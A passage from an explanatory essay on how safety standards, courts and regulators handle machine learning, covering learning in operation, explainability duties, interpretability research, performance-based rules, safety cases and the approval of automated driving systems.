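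An assessor could go further and require the tests to make every unit active at least once and inactive at least once. Two inputs would be enough if every unit was active for one and inactive for the other. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and those two inputs would test only two of them. A network's maker can therefore easily meet the coverage requirement without learning much about the network.

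Regulators are looking for substitutes, and the FAA accepts in its roadmap that learned systems need new methods of assurance. ASTM's standard provides a way to assure learned functions that have a verified monitor. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began working together in 2019 on a standard for machine learning, designated ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

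EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has been addressing AI techniques one group at a time. Its 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the computer looks for patterns without labels. A concept paper in June 2026 added reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

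Symbolic AI came later, even though engineers can often check its explicit rules with ordinary software methods. EASA probably began with the techniques that manufacturers most wanted to use and those that most needed new guidance. A technique that the guidance doesn't yet cover isn't necessarily forbidden, but a company that wants to use it has no agreed way to show that it is safe.

### The exclusions compared

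The standards differ in how much they exclude and in whether a maker can get round the exclusion with evidence:

| Standard | What it excludes or discourages | Where this applies | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | AI for fault correction, unless the assessor accepts a justification | SIL 2 to SIL 4 | Unreliable correction of faults; complexity |
| IEC 61511 | AI and dynamic reconfiguration | General-purpose programmable safety systems configured in a restricted language | Difficulty of understanding and checking the system |
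| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Class III technology, as guidance only | Usage levels A1 to C | No known adequate methods |
| IEC 61508-1, third edition (draft) | Class III software, by leaving it out of scope | Safety functions | No known adequate methods |
| EN 50716 | AI and machine learning in running software | Safety functions, but not support tools | Incomplete data, and difficulty of verification and validation |
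| ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 | No technique by name | – | Some ISO 26262 methods assume hand-written code |
| DO-178C | No technique by name | Airborne software | Traceability is missing, and structural coverage reveals little |

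## Why is learning in operation restricted more than learning beforehand?

Nearly all the standards in the previous section assume that software has stopped changing by the time an assessor examines it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lets AI continue learning in use only at level D, where the AI can't affect the safety function.

The main reason is that test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose an emergency stop retrains itself every night. A rig that triggers it once a minute can test each version 1,440 times in a day. If no test fails, this supports a failure probability of at most about 1 in 480 at 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 2 range. But by the time the tests finish, the machine is already running the next version.

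Learning in operation also makes it harder to combine evidence from many machines. If 10,000 machines run identical software, they can collect 3 million failure-free hours in about 12 days, enough to support a claim of no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. If each machine learns from its own surroundings, there are soon 10,000 different versions of the software, and one machine's record is weak evidence about the safety of the others.

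### How a classifier can lose a case it used to pass

A saw might have a heat sensor to distinguish hands from wood. Its software stores average temperatures of 20 °C for wood and 30 °C for hands, and it stops the blade at any reading above the midpoint, 25 °C. Half the hands in its training data were bare, at 34 °C, and half wore gloves, at 26 °C. The saw passes its tests with both bare and gloved hands.

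In use, the software moves the hand average 1% of the way towards each new hand it detects. In summer the workers take off their gloves, so after n bare hands the average is

34 − 4 × 0.99ⁿ

After 69 bare hands, the average is just over 32 °C and the midpoint is just over 26 °C, so the blade will no longer stop for a gloved hand. This happened because the 69 hands were not representative of those the software would have to detect in winter, even though nothing had broken and the software had labelled them all correctly.

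When the gloves come back, the problem gets worse because the software misclassifies gloved hands as wood, which raises the wood average and so moves the midpoint still higher.

People can also deliberately skew the data a system learns from in operation. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages, partly by teaching it to do so.

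An engineer could let the saw keep learning safely by capping the threshold at 25 °C. No later version could then be less sensitive than the one the assessor tested. Such a limit is much harder to find for a neural network with millions of weights, because nobody knows which combinations of changes would make it miss a gloved hand.

### The passenger-data ruling

The best-known legal restriction on learning in operation comes from *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerned a 2016 directive that requires airlines to send passenger name records (PNR), the booking data they hold, to a national unit. The unit looks for passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, including people nobody yet suspects, by comparing the data with police databases or with "pre-determined" criteria. A person must review every match.

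In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of such criteria: a passenger who bought a ticket at the last moment, paid cash, and flies on a route that drug traffickers often use.

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. In paragraph 194 it held that the word "pre-determined" rules out AI in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change how the unit assesses passengers, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

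Unlike the engineers' objection, this one would remain even with better evidence. A program that rewrote its own criteria might catch more traffickers than fixed rules do, but nobody would have set those criteria in advance.

The Court added in paragraph 195 that AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. The official reviewing the match would then have little to review, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court, for example as discriminatory.

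Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling forbids. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls it a de facto ban on machine learning, to the extent that such systems don't guarantee people an effective legal remedy. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, thinks it covers only systems that can change their criteria without human involvement, or that are too opaque for a court to review, or perhaps only systems with both faults. He accepts that this may include most of the AI available at the time, but warns that security agencies could avoid the ruling by choosing a system it doesn't cover.

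Kuşkonmaz replies that this would not be easy, because choosing a program's inputs in advance doesn't make its rules pre-determined if the program then learns the rules itself. She also argues that a mathematical account of a model may not satisfy the Court, which was concerned with whether people can hold public authorities responsible.

The narrower reading of paragraph 194 is more convincing. A frozen model can't modify anything, so if the Court meant all machine learning, its description of the technology was wrong. The Court also requires units to review their criteria regularly and update them based on experience, partly to reduce false matches. It therefore accepts change as long as people control it.

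However, a frozen neural network could still fail safety requirements because it is opaque. A short decision tree learned from past cases would be more likely to meet them if officials read and approved it before use.

Human control is also a limited safeguard. Gerards points out that officials have stereotypes too, and that it is far from obvious that their profiles would produce fewer errors than an algorithm's. In her Verfassungsblog article, she puts more trust in documentation, clear review criteria and access for courts.

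Later cases have not settled the dispute. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*, the European Data Protection Board complains of a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" by member states but doesn't discuss machine learning.

The question came up again over ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. ETIAS compares applicants with risk indicators such as age range, nationality and occupation. Ligue des droits humains complained that the screening involves AI, and that people might be unable to find out the criteria because nobody sets them beforehand. In *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice only whether the definition of "security risk" is precise enough, and rejected the rest of the challenge. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* lists AI screening among the subjects of the new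 case, but the referred question doesn't mention it, so the Court may not address it.

### Feedback loops

A passenger-screening system that kept learning could also produce data that reinforces its own mistakes. Suppose 100,000 passengers pay cash and 100,000 pay by card, and one in 1,000 in each group is a smuggler. The system flags 10% of the cash payers and 5% of the card payers, at random within each group. Officers search everyone it flags and find ten smugglers who paid cash and five who paid by card. If the system learns from these totals, it will rate cash payers as twice as risky and flag even more of them.

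Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

The article therefore allows learning in operation. The remedy in this example is simple, because dividing the number of smugglers by the number of searches gives one in 1,000 for both groups. The saw's software is harder to correct, because it receives no signal that it has missed a gloved hand until somebody gets hurt.

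### "Self-evolving" safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also restricts learning without banning it. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the regulation requires independent assessment for six categories of higher-risk products. Two of these categories are safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" and machinery with such systems built in.

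A maker can ask an independent body to examine the design, approve and supervise the company's quality system, or examine each machine individually. The maker can't declare compliance on its own, as makers of most machinery can.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". In ordinary English, the phrase suggests a component that continues to change. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it also covers models that have stopped learning, because their complicated behaviour evolved during training. On that view, most safety components based on machine learning would need independent assessment.

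Intertek reads the words too broadly, since a frozen network's behaviour no longer evolves. There is still a good case for independent assessment of a frozen hand detector, because the network is hard to check. Until a court or the Commission settles the meaning, a cautious maker will probably pay for the assessment. Paragraph 194 is similarly unclear, because its phrase about systems that change themselves may or may not include everything a computer has learned.

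For components that continue to learn, the regulation's technical requirements matter more than its rules on who assesses them. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A limit such as the 25 °C cap on the saw's threshold would help to meet this requirement.

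The regulation also introduces the concept of a "substantial modification", which can make whoever modifies a machine responsible for assessing it again. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new definitions recognise that technology can change after it reaches the market. But a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so manufacturers have a reason to plan updates before they sell the machine.

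### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can authorise updates in advance instead of banning them. It proposed a scheme for this in 2019, which has become the predetermined change control plan that a maker submits with the original product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new marketing application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains.

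The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

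Take an imaginary program that finds signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the program on their images. The plan might work as follows:

1. The maker may retrain the program on images from new scanners, but may not use it to look for other diseases.
2. Specialists label the new images without seeing the program's answers.
3. Each new version must find at least 95% of pneumonia cases in a test set that the maker never uses for training. It must reach that figure separately for old and new scanners.
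4. A version that fails stays out of use. If a version passes but later performs badly, hospitals go back to the previous one.

The saw's maker left out the third step. If the maker had tested each new threshold on the original gloved hands, the 69th update would have failed that test.

If such a plan required only that each version's detection rate be no more than one percentage point below the previous version's, twenty updates could reduce detection from 95% to 75% without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore also compare each version with the original, or set a fixed minimum as in the example. The test set also becomes less reliable if the maker keeps adjusting versions until one passes, as with evolutionary search.

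The AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that its provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

### Frozen models in a changing world

Freezing a model has its own risks, because its surroundings keep changing. Gerards argues in her Verfassungsblog article that a passenger-screening algorithm that couldn't adapt to new data would quickly lose relevance. For example, smugglers who learn that cash attracts attention can start paying by card.

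Davis, Lasko and colleagues measured this effect in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models from admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years of patients. The models remained about as good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but all seven, including the ordinary statistical formulas, increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that treated everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk would therefore have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

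The world can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to the three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched its model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

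These results weaken the case for freezing models indefinitely. A test result depends on both the model and the inputs it receives, as in Pai's example of snow-covered airport signs, but freezing controls only the model. An assessor who refuses all updates may be relying on evidence from patients, scanners or roads that differ from the current ones.

Staged updates deal with much of this problem. The maker collects new data while the frozen model runs, trains a new version separately, and tests it on both old and recent cases. It then installs the new version at a few sites before releasing it everywhere. Engineers always know which version each machine is running and what evidence supports it, and the maker can still train on data pooled from the whole fleet.

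The main drawback of staged updates is delay. A hospital that updates its model every three months could have used an unsuitable one for most of the pandemic's first wave. A model that adapted every day might have done better, or it might have learned from hurried diagnoses and an unusual mix of patients. Staged updates therefore work best when somebody monitors the model between releases and can switch it off. This is practical for sepsis warnings because doctors can still look for sepsis without them.

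## Does a duty to explain decisions exclude opaque models?

A lender that freezes its model and tests every update may still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her a loan. Some laws entitle her to an explanation, which a network with millions of weights doesn't obviously provide.

People who call for explainable AI may want different things. An applicant wants the reasons for one decision. An engineer may want to understand how the model turns any application into a result. A regulator may mainly want to predict what the model will do with future applications. Meeting one of these needs doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, the first section's network for eight guard switches is completely predictable even if nobody understands its weights.

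### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. A simpler model that always matched the original could replace it, but one that sometimes differs will give some false explanations. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading the explanation can't tell whether hers is one of them.

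A simple model can closely match an opaque model's outputs and still misrepresent how it works. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, and American judges use it in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused the program of racial bias. But the formula assumed straight-line relationships. If COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way, race may have mattered in the formula only because it made up for the poor fit. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. If Rudin is right, the program could still be unfair, but ProPublica's formula doesn't describe how it works.

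Her argument is weaker against explanations that don't imitate the model. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $200 more monthly income. The lender can check this by changing the income and running the model again, so the statement can be exactly true of a network that nobody understands. But one can't infer much from it about how the network treats other applicants.

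Rudin also uses "black box" for models that are merely secret, such as COMPAS. Publishing COMPAS would end the secrecy but would not address another of her complaints, which is that it needs more than 130 pieces of information. An explanation method would not correct errors in those entries either. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

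### How much accuracy do readable models cost?

If readable models were much less accurate, a ban on opaque ones would harm people. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model. She reports that three if-then rules, based mainly on age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

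Other researchers have confirmed the COMPAS result. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested predictions for about 7,000 defendants in Florida. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, which may show only that rearrest is hard to predict from such data.

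There is better evidence from additive models, which draw a separate curve for the effect of each variable and add up the results. A person can look at the curve for age and see exactly what it contributes. Microsoft researchers published a comparison of their own additive model with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, and XGBoost, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is opaque. The scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking:

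| Task | Weighted formula | Additive model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns over $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Which customers leave a phone company | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.828 |
| Which card payments are fraudulent | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive model loses no accuracy here, though the simplest formula loses some on the income data. In a larger test in 2025, Sven Kruschel, Nico Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven other methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

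Even without a strict trade-off, an opaque model is sometimes more accurate than a readable one. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, beat the previous best methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Small differences in accuracy can matter too, since a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year would make 1,000 more mistakes with a model that is one percentage point less accurate. An additive model with 200 curves is also hard to understand as a whole, even though a person could read any one of them.

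So Rudin is mostly right about tabular data, and a company that wants to use an opaque model there should have to show what it gains. But all this evidence depends on columns that already mean something, such as age or income. A single pixel means almost nothing, because the same pixel can belong to a hand in one picture and a plank in the next. An image model has to build its own useful quantities from thousands of pixels, and people can't read that step. Language has the same problem, since what a word contributes depends on the words around it.

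Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some readability into such networks. One approach is to design a network that shows similar parts of known pictures as the reason for its answer. This tells a person more than a saliency map, which only highlights the parts of the picture that the network used. In her example, a picture of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". But a network that shows similar parts still computes the similarity with its weights, so only the last step becomes readable.

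### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this duty applies even when a lender's algorithm is so complex that the lender can't accurately identify those reasons. The law firm Cooley, in its summary *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), concludes that using such a model may itself break the law.

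The circular didn't prohibit neural networks. It noted that some lenders use after-the-fact explanation methods, and said these lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's objection, but it allows lenders to present evidence that their explanations are accurate.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal probably had limited effect, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and its regulation, which the bureau can't repeal by withdrawing a circular. The law firm Krieg DeVault explains that the bureau's policy was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only where that would reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal therefore wasn't a finding that the circular had misread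 the law. Lenders have lost an official warning about opaque models, but a court could still read the law as the circular did.

### The phone contract in Vienna

European law gives people a broader right. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically given her a poor score. Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested she was creditworthy.

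In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that computers make without human involvement and that significantly affect them. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and to contest the result.

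A court-appointed expert had thought the firm should disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor and a year of comparable scores. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

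A company can produce such a statement for an opaque model, as in the example of the extra $200, so the judgment doesn't require readable models. A company with a readable model wouldn't automatically comply by just publishing the model's rules. In this respect the Court asks for something different from what Rudin wants. In its passenger-data ruling, however, the Court treated opacity as a reason against the technology itself.

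A statement about what would have changed the result can be true but unhelpful. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 and also anyone who owes more than €10,000. An applicant earns €25,000 and owes €15,000. No single change would get her the loan, so a program that looks for one decisive fact will find none. If the lender refuses only people who meet both conditions, either earning more or owing less would be enough, and two accurate programs might give her different reasons. Anyone can spot these problems when there are two readable rules, but with a network that uses 500 facts about her, the lender has to choose which changes to test and may never test the one that matters.

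The ruling therefore limits the choice of model indirectly. A company that can't explain a decision accurately in terms the customer can understand has to change its model or stop leaving the decision to a machine.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate

Rules about weapons that choose their own targets depend more on prediction, because an explanation given afterwards can help a refused borrower contest the decision but can't help a person the weapon has killed. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

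States have discussed the issue for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. By December 2025, their group of experts (the GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on narrower wording. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit using such weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It doesn't mention explainability, but it would have states prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

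This wording regulates how an army uses a weapon at least as much as how the weapon works. The trigger of an ordinary landmine is transparent, but whoever lays the mine can't predict whether a soldier or a child will step on it. Conversely, a ship's captain might switch on an opaque missile-defence system for ten minutes, with no other traffic nearby, and have good reason to expect it to hit only incoming missiles. The draft suggests such limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and number of attacks.

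The July 2026 draft restored explainability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes new requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also calls for prohibiting weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow and then return. Even a perfect, fully explainable bus detector couldn't determine from the bus's appearance whether it was still a lawful target.

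States disagreed about the new words at the group's last session, which began on 31 August. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Mexico and Peru supported them, while Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain said the terms have no distinct legal meaning and suggested dropping "traceable". It wanted outputs to be explainable to the people who decide how to develop and use the system. In credit law, by contrast, the explanation is for the person the decision affects.

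The chair kept the disputed paragraph and clarified its terms, though he told the session that some delegations didn't regard them as agreed terms in the laws of war. According to the United Nations (2026), the group adopted its report by consensus, which was easier than agreeing on a treaty. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to human judgment and control created no new legal standards and that the work shouldn't lead to a binding instrument.

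A conference in November had to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. A funder of policy work, quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), also lists India and Israel among the main opponents.

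The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. Therefore, no treaty excludes opaque models from weapons by requiring explainability, though the existing laws of war still apply to their use.

### What each rule asks for

These rules and proposals ask for different kinds of understanding, so an opaque model can satisfy some of them more easily than others:

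| Rule or proposal | What people must be able to do | Can an opaque model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's proposal | Understand the mechanism | No |
| US credit law | Give accurate reasons for one refusal | Yes, if the lender can check the reasons |
| GDPR | Explain one decision and the procedure behind it | Often, but complexity is no excuse |
| Draft weapons prohibition | Predict and limit the effects of an attack | Yes, in sufficiently restricted conditions |
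| Draft weapons requirements | Predict what the weapon will do and explain it | Depends on how much is "adequate" |

### Can large models become less opaque?

All these answers assume that large networks will stay as opaque as they are now, but some researchers are trying to make them less opaque. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others, and the same weight may play a part in many unrelated tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections.

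The researchers then gave the models simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the corresponding circuit in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

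In the reverse experiment, removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. This partly answers Rudin's objection, because the explanation consists of the model's own parts and the experiment shows that the model's performance depends on them.

Understanding a mechanism can also help predict mistakes. Another circuit tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the text. The researchers inferred that longer text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. An engineer with only a list of past outputs would have had no particular reason to test longer text.

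A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, has thousands of times as many. Nobody yet knows whether complicated abilities, such as judging a loan application written in ordinary prose, have small circuits.

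One way to avoid this drawback is to keep the ordinary model and train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. People could then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. But Rudin's objection applies here too, because the sparse model is a separate model that may not work in quite the same way.

Progress in 2026 has mostly been on models of similar size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, in a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models, and in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. Explaining individual weights still falls far short of explaining what millions of them do together. A later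 section discusses another possible source of explanations, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer.

For now, a lender that needs a readable model can get one more cheaply by fitting an additive model to tabular data than by training a sparse transformer. Sparse transformers would be most useful for images and language, which have no such alternative, but the most capable models for those tasks are far too large for the method.

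## Should rules name the technique or the result?

A lawmaker who wants to keep unreliable software out of blade guards can ban neural networks in them, or can require that a guard fail at most once in 1,000 times it has to act, whatever software it runs. Writers on regulation call the ban prescriptive and the failure limit performance-based.

An inspector can enforce the ban in minutes by checking what software the guard uses, but she needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to confirm with 95% confidence that the guard meets the failure limit. A ban also applies before anyone gets hurt, and a maker can't satisfy it with a product that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. An inspector can still enforce a ban when nobody can estimate how likely a failure is, which would make a failure limit useless.

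However, bans become outdated, as the IEC 61508 entry based on 1980s expert systems did. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read that entry as a practical ban on AI. They list uses it holds back, such as detecting anomalies in nuclear plants and controlling the heaters on railway points. They expected European law to lead to a revised or replacement standard by 2024, but the new edition had not been published by the end of 2026.

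Makers can also evade a ban on a technique by renaming it. They can call the same weighted formula "statistics" in a safety file and "AI" in an advertisement, but a limit on failures applies whatever they call it. Such a limit allows safer products of an unfamiliar kind, which a ban could exclude. A ban on evolved designs, for example, would have kept NASA from using its bent antenna on satellites.

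### How performance rules fail

New Zealand's building code of 1992 largely replaced required materials and methods with required results, such as walls that keep water out. Many builders then put plaster-like cladding directly over untreated timber, so water that got in couldn't drain away. Inspectors had no reliable way to tell from a plan whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for decades. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC estimated that leaks had affected about 42,000 homes and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May traced much of the trouble to weak accountability for results.

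Performance rules can also fail when everyone complies honestly. American regulators used to test airbags by crashing cars at 30 miles per hour with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. Carmakers passed with airbags that inflated very forcefully, which endangered anyone small or sitting close. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to airbags, and many of the victims were children. Airbags saved far more people than that, but the test measured protection for only one kind of passenger.

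Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe another option in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which each firm must identify its own hazards and plan how to control them, and the regulator checks the plan. This suits cases where regulators can't easily measure results and firms differ too much for one prescription to fit. Food companies, for example, work out where bacteria could get into their products and monitor those points.

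### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for a saw with a hand-detecting camera might include this chain:

1. The saw is safe enough because the detector misses at most one hand in 1,000 and the brake stops the blade in time.
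2. The detector is that good because it found all 3,000 hands in a test.
3. The test is relevant because the hands came from 40 workshops over a full year.

An assessor can challenge any step. For example, if all 40 workshops were well lit, the third step and the conclusion fail for dark workshops.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020, applies this approach to self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including known pitfalls, but doesn't prescribe an algorithm, a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk. Makers may leave out some topics if they give reasons, but not others. The standard also requires independent assessment, and measurements during use that would reveal a false assumption. For the saw, the maker might record how bright each workshop is.

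The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of its hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought they should try to show that it is unsafe.

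A safety case also can't make up for missing evidence, so it doesn't remove the limits of testing.

### The UN's rules for automated driving

Safety cases are now central to the international rules for self-driving cars, which countries approved at the UN's forum on vehicle standards on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approval, isn't yet in force. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

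According to the forum's session reports, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the maker's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring of the cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks. So the rules combine a requirement about results with one about management.

The new global rules for driverless vehicles require a result, driving at least as good as a competent human's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance figure. This leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment, because crash statistics mix competent drivers with drunk and sleepy ones.

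In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Professor Siddartha Khastgir calls the rules technology neutral. That may change. In October 2026 Japan proposed discussing whether end-to-end systems, in which one network does the entire driving task, need their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into the network's decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. At another meeting that month, the Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage their data, training and updates, without special tests for AI products. The working group expects to finish its amendments by January 2029.

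### Europe's decisions on Tesla

There has already been a similar debate about Tesla's end-to-end driving system, which RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved for the Netherlands in April 2026. Tesla used to call the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The driver must stay attentive and remains responsible.

The architecture mattered because it affected which route to approval was open. The UN intended Regulation 171, its rules for driver assistance, to be "technologically neutral". Yet two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), explain in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end systems may not meet all of its requirements. Engineers sometimes can't practically hold such a system to specific limits. For example, if a rule sets a maximum time for changing lanes, an engineer can put that number in conventional code, but a network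 has no obvious place for it. Traditional tests also assume more repeatability than these systems offer.

For such cases, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows exemptions for new technology. The maker has to explain why the technology conflicts with the existing rules and present test results showing that a vehicle using it is at least as safe as one that follows them. A prescriptive rule then becomes a default that a maker can depart from with enough evidence. Gouweleeuw and Mostert don't name Tesla in their presentation, and makers can seek exemptions for reasons other than end-to-end networks. RDW notes, for example, that Ford received an Article 39 approval for letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

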